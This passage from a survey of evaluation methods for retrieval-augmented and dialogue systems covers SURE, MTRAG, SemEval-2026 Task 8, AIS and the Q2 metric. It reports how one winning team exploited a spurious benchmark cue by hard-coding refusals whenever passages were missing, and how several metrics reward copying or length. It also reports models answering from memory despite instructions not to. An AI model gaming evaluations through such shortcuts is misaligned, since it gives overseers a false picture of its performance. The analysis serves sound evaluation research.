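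To see how the scoring works, take the earlier sentence about New York's boroughs and the question of when they became one city. The plain version is the sentence itself. In SURE's JSON template, it becomes:

`{ "title": "New York City", "text": "The five boroughs of New York were consolidated into a single city in 1898." }`

Suppose a model answers "1898" when it reads the plain version and "NO-RES" when it reads the JSON. Each response scores 1 if it contains a correct answer and 0 if not, and the two scores give

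C = score with the original − score with the new version

Here C is 1 − 0 = 1, which counts as a loss. A change from wrong to right gives −1, a win, and C is 0 if the model was right both times or wrong both times. The robustness rate is the share of pairs for which C is 0. Suppose that, out of ten pairs, a model is right both times on six, wrong both times on two, and has one loss and one win. Its accuracy is 70% before and after the change, but its robustness rate is 80%. The rate therefore reflects changes that cancel out in the accuracy figure. It does not measure quality, since a model that is always wrong scores 100%.

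These are some of the results for Mistral-7B, on questions it could answer from memory and passages that contained the answer:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Losses | Wins | Robustness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler wording | 73.0% | 73.4% | 7.3% | 7.7% | 85.0% |
| Reversed sentences | 69.9% | 69.7% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 89.3% |
| HTML | 70.8% | 65.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 87.0% |
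| Markdown | 70.8% | 70.4% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 92.5% |

Simplifying the wording changed the outcome for 15% of the pairs but barely changed accuracy. HTML clearly lowered accuracy, especially for Llama-3.1-8B, which fell from 63.9% to 55.8%. Markdown raised the same model's accuracy to 67.0%. Where wins and losses balance, as they do for reversed sentences, some of the changes may be due to chance, because the models chose words with slight randomness. Chance is a poor explanation for the HTML results, where losses outnumber wins by more than two to one.

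In the experiment, Mistral-7B also sometimes answered from memory. When the answer was in the model's memory but not in the passage, it still answered correctly about 11% of the time, although its instructions were to output "NO-RES". Llama-3.1-8B did so about 4% of the time.

### Six larger models

For the larger models, Yang, Wu and colleagues built a harder test set, SIG_Wiki, from pairs on which both small models' answers had switched between right and wrong. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Large, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3, and all six were sensitive to at least some of the changes. GPT-4o did well overall, but its robustness rate was only 89% when the passage included a Twitter link. The table gives the rates for two of the six and for two attempts to improve robustness by having the model reason first. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3,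 and in Chain-of-Note, the model writes out its rationale before answering.

| Feature changed | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B with Chain-of-Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 96.5% | 84.5% | 78.5% | 74.0% |
| Origin | 93.6% | 87.3% | 76.0% | 81.7% |
| Order | 95.6% | 83.3% | 88.6% | 66.7% |
| Format | 94.0% | 87.0% | 92.5% | 84.8% |
| Metadata | 96.5% | 87.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |

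Reasoning mostly reduced robustness. In the Qwen2.5 family, robustness tended to rise with model size up to 32 billion parameters, then fell at 72 billion for style, origin and order.

These rates overstate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, because the pairs were chosen for difficulty. On a second set, built from web passages found through Bing without selecting for difficulty, even the two small models had rates between 87.5% and 99%. Llama-3.1-8B should score close to zero on the harder set, since those pairs were chosen because it had failed them, yet its rates are 10% to 24% for four of the features and 94% for metadata. The paper does not explain this. Either many of the original changes happened by chance, or the researchers chose the metadata pairs differently.

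SURE shows that the form of a passage can affect a large model's answer even when the content stays the same. This effect is weaker than the shortcut learning described earlier, in which a cue replaces the content. A model that answers correctly from plain text but fails on HTML uses the passage, but not reliably. All six models also date from 2024, and SURE tested them on standalone questions, not in conversation.

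### Conversations in MTRAG

*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) tests systems on whole conversations. Hired annotators at IBM chatted with a working RAG system, correcting its retrieved passages and answers as they went. They had to edit the answer on 92% of the turns. The 110 resulting conversations average 7.7 turns. Each turn, together with everything before it, is one task, for a total of 842. The documents come from Wikipedia, a personal finance forum, US government websites and a cloud provider's technical documentation.

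The researchers ran nine models in three settings. In the "reference" setting, the model receives the passages that the annotators approved, or none if the question is unanswerable, so the documents are fixed and retrieval is not involved. In the second setting, the model receives the approved passages plus enough retrieved ones to make five. In the full RAG setting, it receives the top five search results.

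Each reply is given three scores from 0 to 1. For the first, a language-model judge estimates how well the passages support the reply. The other two compare the reply with the annotators' corrected answer, one mostly by similarity of wording and meaning and the other using a panel of judges. A separate model detects replies that amount to "I don't know". Such a reply scores 1 if the question is unanswerable and 0 if it is answerable. Any other reply to an unanswerable question scores 0.

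| Reference setting | Declined unanswerable questions | Support score, first turn | Support score, later turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' answers | 87% | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20% | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Command-R+ | 13% | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7% | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

The prompt specified what the models should say if the documents did not contain the answer. The 55 unanswerable questions came with no documents, so bad retrieval cannot explain why GPT-4o tried to answer four out of five of them. Any facts in those replies must have come from earlier turns or from its training, so the most likely fault is that it answered from memory, not that it relied on a surface feature of a passage. Llama 3.1 70B has the best rate on these questions partly because it says "I don't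 know" too often, even when the documents contain the answer.

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o answers partly from memory even though it has been given passages. A user who has been discussing the Marvel character Doctor Strange asks how many films the character appears in. GPT-4o lists the films in the passages and then adds *Doctor Strange in the Multiverse of Madness*, a real film that the passages never name. The annotators' answer wrongly counts *The Amazing Spider-Man* among the films, although the passage is about Doctor Strange's appearances in the comic of that name.

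### Why later turns go worse

The support scores of all nine models fell by 7 to 24 points after the first turn, while those of the annotators' answers fell by 3 points. The documents were fixed, so the search did not cause this drop. A build-up of unanswerable questions did not cause it either, because unanswerable or small-talk turns make up about 7% of first turns and 8% of later ones.

Models could still do worse on later questions for several reasons. The later questions differ from the earlier ones and may be harder. A model may also misread a question that depends on something said earlier, or wrongly decline to answer and score zero. CHARP avoids the first problem by matching easy and hard questions, but MTRAG has no such pairs. MTRAG's late-turn results are good evidence that conversation makes answering from documents harder, but they cannot show that reliance on surface cues is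 the cause.

In a deployed system, retrieval makes answers on later turns even worse. Elser, the best-performing search model, found 89% of the relevant passages in its top five results on first turns but 47% on later turns, even with rewritten questions. Rewriting difficulties explain only a little of this drop, since Elser found just 48% for later questions that made sense on their own.

The effect on the final answers looks smaller. IBM's *MTRAGEval* page ranks systems by the harmonic mean of the three scores, which a single low score pulls down sharply. GPT-4o gets 0.60 with the annotators' passages and 0.53 with retrieved ones. The annotators' own answers get 0.89 with their passages, so most of GPT-4o's shortfall remains when retrieval is perfect. But two of the three scores measure similarity to the annotators' answers, which exaggerates the shortfall. When people rated faithfulness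 from 1 to 4 on answerable questions, GPT-4o got 3.5 and the annotators' answers got 3.8.

### Harder questions in MTRAG-UN

In *MTRAG-UN*, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) focused on the situations that had caused trouble. They collected 666 new conversations and took one turn from each, usually a difficult one. They also added banking and telecommunications to the original four domains. Unanswerable and partly answerable questions make up 28% of the tasks, up from 15%, and only 8% of the tasks are first turns. The benchmark also includes underspecified questions, which the system should answer by asking what the user means.

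With fixed documents, the best of 13 models, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, had a support score of 0.65, against 0.85 for the human-corrected answers. With retrieved documents, its score fell to 0.59, and the other models' scores also fell by only 1 to 6 points. These small drops can understate the harm from retrieval, because an answer that accurately reports an irrelevant passage still gets a high support score. When judges compared gpt-oss-120b's answers with the human-corrected ones, they gave it 0.76 with fixed documents and 0.65 with retrieved ones.

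Results on unanswerable questions were better than in the first benchmark. DeepSeek-V3 and the gpt-oss models often replied that they had no answer, although most of the others still did worse on these questions than on answerable ones. Every model did badly on underspecified questions. They tended to answer one plausible interpretation, even though they were prompted to ask for clarification. The passages can fully support such a reply, so this failure is about understanding the user and isn't evidence that the model ignored its source.

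### SemEval-2026 Task 8

SemEval is a yearly series of competitions in language processing. Task 8 of the 2026 edition used MTRAG for development and had three parts: finding passages (Task A), answering from passages the organizers supplied (Task B), and doing both (Task C). The organizers scored Task A with nDCG@5, which is highest when the relevant passages come first among the top five results. They scored the other two with the harmonic mean described above.

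| Part | Leading teams | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: retrieval | AILS-NTUA | 0.578 |
| | uva-irlab-conv | 0.548 |
| | Sifei | 0.545 |
| B: supplied passages | RaguTeam | 0.783 |
| C: full system | GenAIus | 0.586 |
| | HowardU-AI4PC | 0.580 |
| | 5ting | 0.560 |

The best retrieval systems all rewrote the user's question before searching. The system in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Athanasiou, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) produced five rewrites, searched with Elser, re-sorted the results and merged the lists. Elser had an advantage because the annotators had used it to find passages when they built the benchmark. The leading full systems, GenAIus and HowardU-AI4PC, combined several rewrites with both keyword search and search by meaning. They also used HyDE, which searches with an invented answer in place of the question. GenAIus then passed the results to GPT-4o, and HowardU-AI4PC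 passed them to Llama-3.3-70B, both without examples or further training.

Much of Sifei's trouble in later turns starts with the search. In *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, Meng and Ilvovsky (2026) examined the questions on which their system scored below 0.2. In 85.7% of these, no relevant passage appeared in the top ten results, and the cases clustered in later turns, especially after the fifth. In such cases, a language model may give a wrong answer even though it uses the retrieved passages properly.

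Better retrieval did not guarantee better answers. Sifei came third in retrieval but fifteenth in Task C, with 0.531. The system in Nguyen (2026), *5ting at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, scored only 0.472 in retrieval but came third in Task C. It used a language model to re-sort the passages and restricted the answer to the retrieved evidence. The split was even wider for the system in Elchafei, Emam and colleagues (2026), *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8*. Judges gave its answers 0.65 when comparing them with the reference answers, but its support score was 0.27. This could happen if the model answered from memory. It could also happen if the judge did not see everything the model read, since the system searches short pieces of text but gives the model the longer sections around them.

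### A shortcut in the competition itself

Task B holds the documents fixed, so it should be the best test of how well models use a source. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system. Seven language models each wrote an answer, then GPT-4o-mini scored how well the documents supported each one and picked the best.

The team also noticed that all 97 unanswerable questions came with no passages. They added a rule to reply "I don't have an answer" whenever the passages were missing, which scored perfectly on all 97. The link between missing passages and unanswerable questions is a spurious correlation in the benchmark, since a real search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. The 97 perfect scores contributed 0.23 of the final 0.78, and the average over the remaining questions was roughly 0.7.

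Bondarenko and colleagues argue that the shortcut does not explain their success, because the combined system also beat each single model on answerable questions. But it scored 0.785 on those questions, against 0.782 for GLM-4.6, the best single model, and a margin of 0.003 on 285 questions is too small to settle the matter. Their choice of judge probably also helped the score. GPT-4o-mini rated the support for the answers it had picked at 0.98, while the organizers' official figure was 0.93.

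Four of the seven models also had instructions to copy phrases word for word from the source. The team had used Gemini to find patterns in MTRAG's example answers, then turned those patterns into a prompt. In a trial on 96 examples, this prompt raised the score from 0.721 to 0.757. Copying was one of its five instructions, so how much it contributed is unclear. A revised prompt that encouraged the most helpful answer possible cut the score to 0.648, mainly because the models stopped declining unanswerable questions. Whether a model answers without support therefore depends partly on the developer's instructions.

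### Rates for newer models

The same 2026 paper gives refusal rates for three models on the 97 questions without passages. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in late 2025, declined 79.4% of them and tried to answer the other 20. Meno-Lite-0.1, a 7-billion-parameter model that the team had trained for this kind of work, declined 54%, and the older Qwen2.5-32B declined only 23.7%. All three were shown an example of how to decline and told explicitly, through the prompt format, that there were no documents for the question.

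Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate is far above GPT-4o's 20% in MTRAG, but the questions and prompts were different, so the gap does not measure progress precisely. These figures also don't give the rate of unsupported answers in normal use, where most questions have an answer and the search returns passages that look relevant.

For answers in general, the paper reports average support scores of 0.90 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview (also from late 2025), 0.89 for GLM-4.6 and 0.84 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The judge can give partial credit, so a score of 0.90 does not mean that 10% of the replies are unsupported. The ranking is also doubtful, because the team did not run most of the models on the questions without passages and instead used an automatic refusal, which gets full marks. Claude 4.5 Haiku had to answer those questions itself. On answerable questions alone, Claude 4.5 Haiku's combined score was 0.78,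 the same as GLM-4.6's and slightly above Gemini's 0.77.

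## Checking a response against its source: AIS and Q2

The results so far depend on very different judges of whether a source supports a response, from linguistics students to FaithDial's critic and language models, and these judges did not always apply the same standard. In 2021 two groups tried to make the judgment more precise, and later work builds on both efforts. AIS (Attributable to Identified Sources) is a formal definition with a procedure for human annotators, and Q2 is an automatic metric based on question answering.

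### From a reply to a proposition

AIS starts from the "According to" test described earlier, which only works on a sentence that makes sense by itself, and replies in conversation often don't. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and the system names *Wonderwall Music*. The user then asks how old Harrison was when it was released, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". To judge whether a source supports this reply, a reader must first work out who "he" is and which moment the reply refers to.

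Linguists call the full proposition that an utterance expresses in context its explicature. Here it is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". In the formal definition, s is a sentence and c is its context, which consists of the earlier conversation and the time t. The explicature E(c, s) means the same with no conversation before it as s means in c. If the meaning of s is unclear even in context, E(c, s) is NULL. A sentence in context is AIS when four conditions hold:

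1. The system provides a source P (one or more parts of some larger collection) along with s.
2. E(c, s) is not NULL.
3. E(c, s) is a standalone proposition, meaning a declarative sentence that people can interpret once they know the time.
4. A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, E(c, s)".

A question can never meet the third condition. "George Harrison was 25 years old" also fails because it doesn't say when he was that age. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" passes because the date can be worked out from the time of speaking. The fragment "25 years old" can also pass because it expresses a complete statement in this conversation.

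The conversation history helps determine what a reply means, but it does not count as evidence. In one case, a model that could not see the source repeated part of an earlier answer about the band The Verve. All five annotators marked the reply as unsupported because the source did not contain the claim. This standard is stricter than the rule Ali and colleagues gave Claude, which accepted the history as support.

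### Two questions for annotators

Annotators answer two yes-or-no questions about each reply and don't need to learn the formal terms. The questions apply to "he was 25 years old" as follows.

The first screen shows annotators the conversation and the reply but not the source, and they judge whether all the information in the reply is interpretable. This reply is interpretable because "he" can only be Harrison and the user has just asked about the album's release. If the reply had been "it was 25", the answer would be no, and the annotation would end there. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source was crucial at this stage, since people who can see it may use it to make sense of an unclear reply.

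On the second screen, the annotator also sees the source and judges whether it fully supports the reply. The source gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his debut solo album as November 1968. He had turned 25 that February, so the source does fully support the reply, although the annotator has to subtract the dates to confirm it.

Measures of copying would not show whether the source supports this reply. Only two of its five words, "was" and "25", occur in the source, where 25 is the day of the month on which Harrison was born. The false reply "he was 29 years old" would have the same coverage, because the source gives his date of death as 29 November.

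One unsupported detail is enough to fail a reply, as with the labels of Dziri and colleagues. A source that dates the opening of the New York subway to 1904 does not support "late 1904". Annotators must ignore whether the reply answers the user's question. They can flag an item they cannot judge, such as one whose source mentions "the event" without naming it.

### Agreement and results on conversations

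Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India, were trained for the task. Five annotators judged each reply, and the researchers used the majority verdict. On the support question, agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.79 for Wizard of Wikipedia and 0.76 for QReCC, a collection of question-and-answer conversations.

For interpretability, alpha was 0.91 on QReCC but only 0.60 on Wizard of Wikipedia, even though pairs of annotators on Wizard of Wikipedia gave the same answer 93% of the time. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, which is high when nearly every reply is interpretable, as was the case there.

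The annotators agreed less well with experts. Two of the paper's authors rated 50 QReCC replies, and alpha between their consensus and the annotators was 0.54 on both questions. Most disagreements about support concerned names, as when a reply said "john mayer" and the document said only "mayer". The annotators tended to accept such replies when the experts rejected them, so the published rates are probably a little higher than the experts' would be.

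Each row of the table gives results for 200 replies. The last column is the product of the two before it, and the Wizard of Wikipedia figures exclude flagged items.

| Replies | Interpretable | Supported, among the interpretable | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **QReCC** | | | |
| T5-small, no training on the task | 43.0% | 82.6% | 36% |
| T5-small, trained, source withheld | 57.8% | 25.2% | 15% |
| T5-small, trained, source given | 99.0% | 87.9% | 87% |
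| Reference answers | 99.0% | 87.8% | 87% |
| **Wizard of Wikipedia** | | | |
| The dataset's original system | 84.4% | 19.8% | 17% |
| dodecaDialogue | 100.0% | 60.1% | 60% |
| T5 | 98.4% | 39.8% | 39% |
| T5 with control tags | 99.5% | 92.4% | 92% |
| Human replies | 100.0% | 15.6% | 16% |

The support column can be misleading on its own. On QReCC, the untrained model scored close to the trained one, but most of its replies made no sense, so annotators never judged whether the source supported them. Withholding the source cut the trained model's rate from 87% to 15%, as expected if the annotators are measuring support.

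The human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia do worst. This fits the audit by Dziri and colleagues, although that audit found about a third of the replies supported. Rashkin and colleagues sampled only replies to messages containing a question mark, so the two figures need not match.

The control tags from CTRL-DIALOG do very well here, but the annotators did not judge whether the replies suited the conversation. When a user asked in what era the British Invasion in music happened, one QReCC model replied with a list of bands. The annotators correctly followed the rules in marking this reply as supported.

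### Vague names, opinions and small talk

Annotators use the first question to identify vague replies, but the source can be vague too. One reply listed an award won by Ann Veneman, a former head of UNICEF. The document listed the same award but called her only "she" and "veneman", and three of five annotators rejected the reply. Rashkin and colleagues concluded that the guidelines must set conventions for names, and suggested that users of AIS separate unanimous judgments from contested ones.

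Opinions are a bigger problem in dialogue. The guidelines reject "louis xiv, his successor, was a very good person" because the source contains no such praise. In Wizard of Wikipedia, a worker wrote "my parents are from kentucky!" before stating a fact about the state's location, and the personal remark alone made the reply fail. A low AIS score may therefore come from friendly remarks and be weak evidence of invented facts.

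Rashkin and colleagues don't apply AIS to questions or commands, and they acknowledge that strict attribution can conflict with the aims of a chatty system. They are unsure how to judge a reply that mixes information with entertainment, and whether systems that blur the two should exist at all. They mention scoring each sentence separately instead of giving one verdict on the whole reply.

Later work has moved towards smaller units. *LAQuer* (2025) had annotators apply AIS to single facts, each rewritten to stand alone, and averaged their verdicts. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, describe Auto-AIS, which replaces the annotators with an entailment classifier and estimates the proportion of sentences that the source supports. A five-sentence reply with one invented sentence scores 0.8 on this measure but would fail under the original AIS rule.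 Schreieder and colleagues surveyed 134 papers and found that human evaluation still varies widely despite the shared definition, with many studies using their own measures.

### How Q2 works

AIS is slow. Even with practice, each judgment on a conversation took annotators 73 seconds on average, which comes to about six minutes for the five judgments on one reply. Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, offered an automatic check, adapting an idea from research on summaries. If a reply is consistent with its source, then a question that the reply answers should get a similar answer from the source. The program works in six steps:

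1. It marks the names and noun phrases in the reply. Honovich and colleagues call these informative spans.
2. For each span, a T5 model writes five questions to which the span should be the answer.
3. A second model answers each question from the reply. If it does not return exactly the original span, the program drops the question. It also drops questions that have "I" or "you" as their subject or that contain "my" or "your". The best-ranked remaining question for each span goes forward.
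4. The same model answers that question from the source, or reports that the source has no answer.
5. The program compares the two answers. Identical answers score 1, and a missing answer scores 0. In all other cases, an entailment classifier judges whether the reply's answer follows from the source's answer, with the question placed in front of both for context. Entailment scores 1 and contradiction 0. If the classifier finds neither, the score depends on how many words the answers share.
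6. The average over all questions is the score of the reply.

The entailment classifier in step 5 was the main innovation. Earlier metrics of this type compared answers word by word, so "LA" and "Los Angeles" would score 0. If step 3 leaves no questions, Q2 applies the classifier to the whole reply and the whole source. It then gives 1 for entailment, 0 for contradiction and 0.5 for neither.

This example reuses the earlier source sentence, "The five boroughs of New York were consolidated into a single city in 1898", with a correct paraphrase and a near-copy that has the wrong date. The questions are invented for illustration.

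| Question | Answer in the reply | Answer in the source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supported: "New York became one city near the end of the nineteenth century"** | | | **1.00** |
| Which place became one city? | New York | New York | 1 |
| What did New York become? | one city | a single city | 1 |
| When did New York become one city? | the end of the nineteenth century | 1898 | 1 |
| **Unsupported: "The five boroughs of New York were consolidated into a single city in 1989"** | | | **0.75** |
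| What were consolidated into a single city? | the five boroughs | the five boroughs | 1 |
| Where are the five boroughs? | New York | New York | 1 |
| What did the boroughs become? | a single city | a single city | 1 |
| When were the boroughs consolidated? | 1989 | 1898 | 0 |

Q2 ranks the two replies correctly here, while coverage and density ranked them in the wrong order. But if the classifier failed to match 1898 with the end of the nineteenth century, the paraphrase would drop to 0.67, below the 0.75 for the reply with the wrong date. That 0.75 is also a high score for a reply whose only checkable date is false.

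### Q2 against simpler metrics

To test Q2, three of the paper's authors labelled replies from two systems trained on Wizard of Wikipedia: dodecaDialogue and MemNet, the dataset's original system. They read each system's output until they had 150 unsupported and 150 supported replies from it, choosing unsupported replies that were challenging but clear and coherent. They then labelled the other system's reply in the same conversations, which brought the total to 1,088 replies. Their agreement on a sample of 100 was high (0.853).

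Honovich and colleagues also checked whether length was a surface cue and found that supported and unsupported replies had almost the same average length. Word overlap with the source was a cue, however, averaging 0.53 in MemNet's supported replies and 0.27 in its unsupported ones.

With a cut-off of 0.5, Q2 correctly classified 77.3% of the 600 replies chosen at the start. Guessing would be right half the time. Without the entailment step, Q2's accuracy fell to 73.1%, and an entailment classifier applied directly to the source and reply reached 65.3%. Q2 identified 87% of the unsupported replies but wrongly rejected about a third of the supported ones. The researchers chose the cut-off arbitrarily and expected tuning it to help.

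They also simulated systems in which between 5% and 25% of replies were unsupported, to test whether each metric could rank them correctly. Q2's average correlation with the human labels was 0.98, against 0.92 for the entailment classifier, 0.88 for word overlap, 0.85 for BERTScore and 0.31 for BLEU. This evidence is weaker than it looks because each correlation covers only five simulated systems, and the interval for word overlap runs from 0.5 to 1. A plain count of shared words may be good enough to rank whole systems even when it is unreliable for single replies.

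Q2 also did better than the alternatives on two other datasets. On 260 TopicalChat replies, its scores had a correlation of 0.46 with human ratings of whether a reply used its source, slightly above the best earlier metric at 0.45. On a second type of correlation, the figures were 0.47 and 0.32. On Dialogue NLI, which tests whether a speaker's lines are consistent with one another or with a description of the speaker, Q2's accuracy was 74.5%, against 67.4% for the entailment classifier alone.

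The most direct test for spurious cues is in the paper's appendix. The researchers replaced the source with one from a different conversation, which left 99.6% of the questions without an answer and brought the average score to 0. A metric based on the style of the replies would have given much the same scores as before. FaithDial's critic may rely partly on style, and the same swap would be a good way to test this.

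Honovich later led *TRUE* (2022), a wider comparison that tested other metrics and a larger version of Q2 on 11 labelled text datasets. It rated each metric by AUROC, the chance that the metric scores a random supported case above a random unsupported one.

| Test data | Q2 | Entailment classifier | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Q2 dialogue replies | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| PAWS, sentence pairs with mostly the same words | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
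| Average over nine collections | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

In one PAWS pair, the first sentence says that tracks were "produced by Tommy Lee" with Michael Beinhorn on drums, and the second swaps the two names. Word overlap is no better than guessing on such pairs, while Q2 does well because the question "Who produced the tracks?" gets a different answer from each sentence. On BEGIN, however, even word overlap beat Q2. Averaging Q2's scores with those of two entailment methods raised the figure for the nine collections to 0.86, so Q2 and the entailment methods make partly different mistakes.

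### Where the questions go wrong

Q2 could not generate a valid question for 6% to 8% of replies in the labelled samples. In randomly chosen replies the figure was about 20%, mostly because of small talk. Pronouns are another cause. "He won an album of his own in 2015" yields poor questions unless "he" is identified, and Q2 does not use the dialogue history to identify him. Honovich and colleagues report that resolving pronouns first let Q2 generate questions for more replies, and they planned to separate small talk from factual content.

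Until then, Q2 falls back on the entailment classifier. A friendly reply with no facts would typically get "neither", which scores 0.5 and counts as unsupported under the paper's cut-off. The accuracy figures barely measure this problem, because the annotators skipped supported replies that were only small talk.

The filter can also miss opinions. For the reply "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue", Q2 generated the question "What is purple?", which the filter kept because it contains neither "I" nor "my". The reply's answer, "my favorite color", did not match the source's, so a faithful reply lost points. In *TRUE*, personal remarks caused errors in 10 of the 62 dialogue replies examined, and the researchers suggest removing non-factual parts before scoring.

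AIS would reject the purple reply too, but in its case the definition requires the rejection. Honovich and colleagues exclude opinions from the check, so they count the same reply as faithful. An AIS rate and a Q2 score for the same chatbot could therefore differ widely without either being wrong.

When the answering model finds no answer to a question in the source, the reply may contain invented information, or the model may have missed the answer. The model found no answer to 55% to 62% of the questions about unsupported replies, but also to 10% to 15% of those about supported ones, and each of these questions scored 0. Better models should reduce such errors. Honovich and colleagues tried smaller models instead, and the gap between the scores of supported and unsupported replies shrank only slightly.

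A deeper problem lies in the questions themselves. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) studied QuestEval and QAFactEval, two metrics of the same design, on news summaries. Both were often good at detecting that a summary contained an error but poor at locating it. Marking every content word that did not appear in the source located errors better. The main reason was that questions inherit mistakes from the text they come from. If a summary wrongly adds that someone has collected matchbox labels "for the past 15 years", the program may generate the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The source doesn't answer that question, so the metric marks "matchbox labels" as the error, even though that part is correct. Questions written by people did not solve the problem.

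Kamoi and colleagues did not test Q2, but one of Q2's own successful examples shows the same pattern. The reply is "coffee is very acidic", and the source describes coffee as slightly acidic. Q2 generates the question "What is very acidic?", finds no answer in the source and correctly gives a score of 0. But it marks "coffee" as the wrong span, when the mistake is "very". Q2 only selects names and noun phrases to generate questions about, so it caught the error only because the question about "coffee" also contained "very". This weakens the claim by Honovich and colleagues that Q2's questions and answers can highlight the unsupported part of a reply, although the score for the whole reply may still be right.

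Errors that the questions inherit from the reply could also change the New York result. If every question about the false reply included "in 1989", the source might not contain an answer to any of them, and the score would then fall from 0.75 to 0. The same reply can pass or fail depending on how much of it the questions repeat.

Averaging the question scores can hide an error that the questions don't repeat. One summary in *TRUE* reported that police had questioned a French politician and his wife over claims that she "worked illegally", when the claims were that she was paid for fake work. Most of the questions had the same answer in the summary and its source, so Q2 gave a high score. *TRUE* suggests using the lowest question score instead of the average. This would correctly give the reply with the wrong date a 0, but it would also give a 0 to any supported reply for which a single question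 went wrong.

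## Word overlap and length compared with trained metrics

In *TRUE* (2022), trained metrics did better on average than simple word overlap, but word overlap beat one of them, Q2, on the BEGIN dataset. Durmus and colleagues found more such cases the same year. They suspected that some trained metrics had learned to detect copying, fluency or length, which often accompany a good response, instead of the quality they were meant to measure.

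### A formal test for a spurious metric

The test uses three scores for each response. F is the metric's score, H is the score that people give, and S is a surface feature such as density. S is a spurious correlate if it is correlated with H in the evaluation data but not in a carefully built test set. The metric is spuriously correlated with S if two conditions hold:

1. F and H are highly correlated in the evaluation data but not in the test set.
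2. F is still correlated with S in the test set.

A program can agree with people on most responses even if it only detects copying. Suppose a dataset has 50 near-copies of the source, 45 of them supported, and 50 free rewordings, 5 of them supported. A program that accepts every near-copy and rejects every rewording agrees with people on 90 of the 100 responses. In a test set where half of the near-copies and half of the rewordings are supported, the same program is right half the time, no better than guessing.

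The second condition matters because a metric can fail on a test set for other reasons. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested an entailment classifier on sentence pairs that share most of their words but do not follow from each other. It was right on 93.6% of such pairs from MNLI, the collection it was trained on, and on 56.2% of those from HANS, a set designed to expose reliance on word overlap. Some of the drop may come from unfamiliar grammar, because the HANS pairs also contain constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as sentences beginning with "Probably".

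### Copying and support in dialogue

Durmus and colleagues studied support in dialogue using replies from Wizard of Wikipedia that people had labelled for the first version of BEGIN according to whether the source entails the reply. They compared coverage and density with two trained metrics, MNLI+Adv and USL-H. MNLI+Adv is an entailment classifier trained on examples that its developers made by altering source texts. USL-H combines scores for three aspects of response quality.

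Coverage and density both agreed with the human labels significantly better than either trained metric did. The trained metrics were also more closely correlated with the two copying measures than with the labels:

| Correlation with | MNLI+Adv | USL-H |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.373 | 0.298 |
| Coverage | 0.451 | 0.467 |
| Density | 0.514 | 0.515 |

USL-H was designed to measure general quality, so its weak result here is unsurprising. MNLI+Adv was designed for this task, but a calculation that involves no understanding of the text outperformed it.

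These correlations do not complete the formal test, because any accurate metric would correlate with density on data where copied replies are usually supported. Mistakes in the human labels also lower every correlation with them, while density has no such noise. Testing whether MNLI+Adv relies on copying would require dialogue replies in which copying does not predict support, and Durmus and colleagues did not build such a set. But since density did better than MNLI+Adv on this data, a correlation of 0.373 with human labels is no evidence that a metric can do more than detect copying.

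### Length and perplexity

For response quality in general, Durmus and colleagues used two other surface features, length and perplexity. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, in this case GPT-2. For a reply of L words, where the model gave the i-th word a probability of pᵢ after reading the words before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × Σ log pᵢ)

If every word had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. Fluent, ordinary sentences have lower perplexity than garbled ones. Neither feature depends on the conversation, so a fluent remark about limes would score the same whether the user had asked about fruit or taxes.

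The three trained metrics were USL-H; DialogRPT, which predicts the replies and upvotes a comment would get on Reddit; and MAUDE, which was trained to tell real replies from corrupted ones. The first figure in each cell is the metric's correlation with human ratings, and the second is its correlation with length.

| Metric | PersonaChat | TopicalChat | DailyDialog |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialogRPT | −0.03 / 0.09 | 0.12 / 0.27 | 0.03 / 0.36 |
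| MAUDE | 0.30 / −0.09 | 0.14 / −0.19 | −0.07 / 0.10 |
| USL-H | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.32 / 0.36 | 0.09 / −0.21 |

On TopicalChat, a simple combination of length and perplexity agreed with human judgments significantly better than all three trained metrics. On PersonaChat, a set of conversations between people playing assigned characters, USL-H did best and the combination came close. Perplexity alone matched USL-H on DailyDialog, which covers everyday topics, but all the trained metrics did poorly there, with correlations no higher than 0.09.

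The evidence that these metrics rely on length is weaker than the evidence that they rely on copying. USL-H's scores rise with length on two datasets and fall on the third, so it can't simply be giving longer replies higher scores. MAUDE's scores correlate more closely with perplexity (0.37 on PersonaChat) than with length.

### Ranking summarization systems

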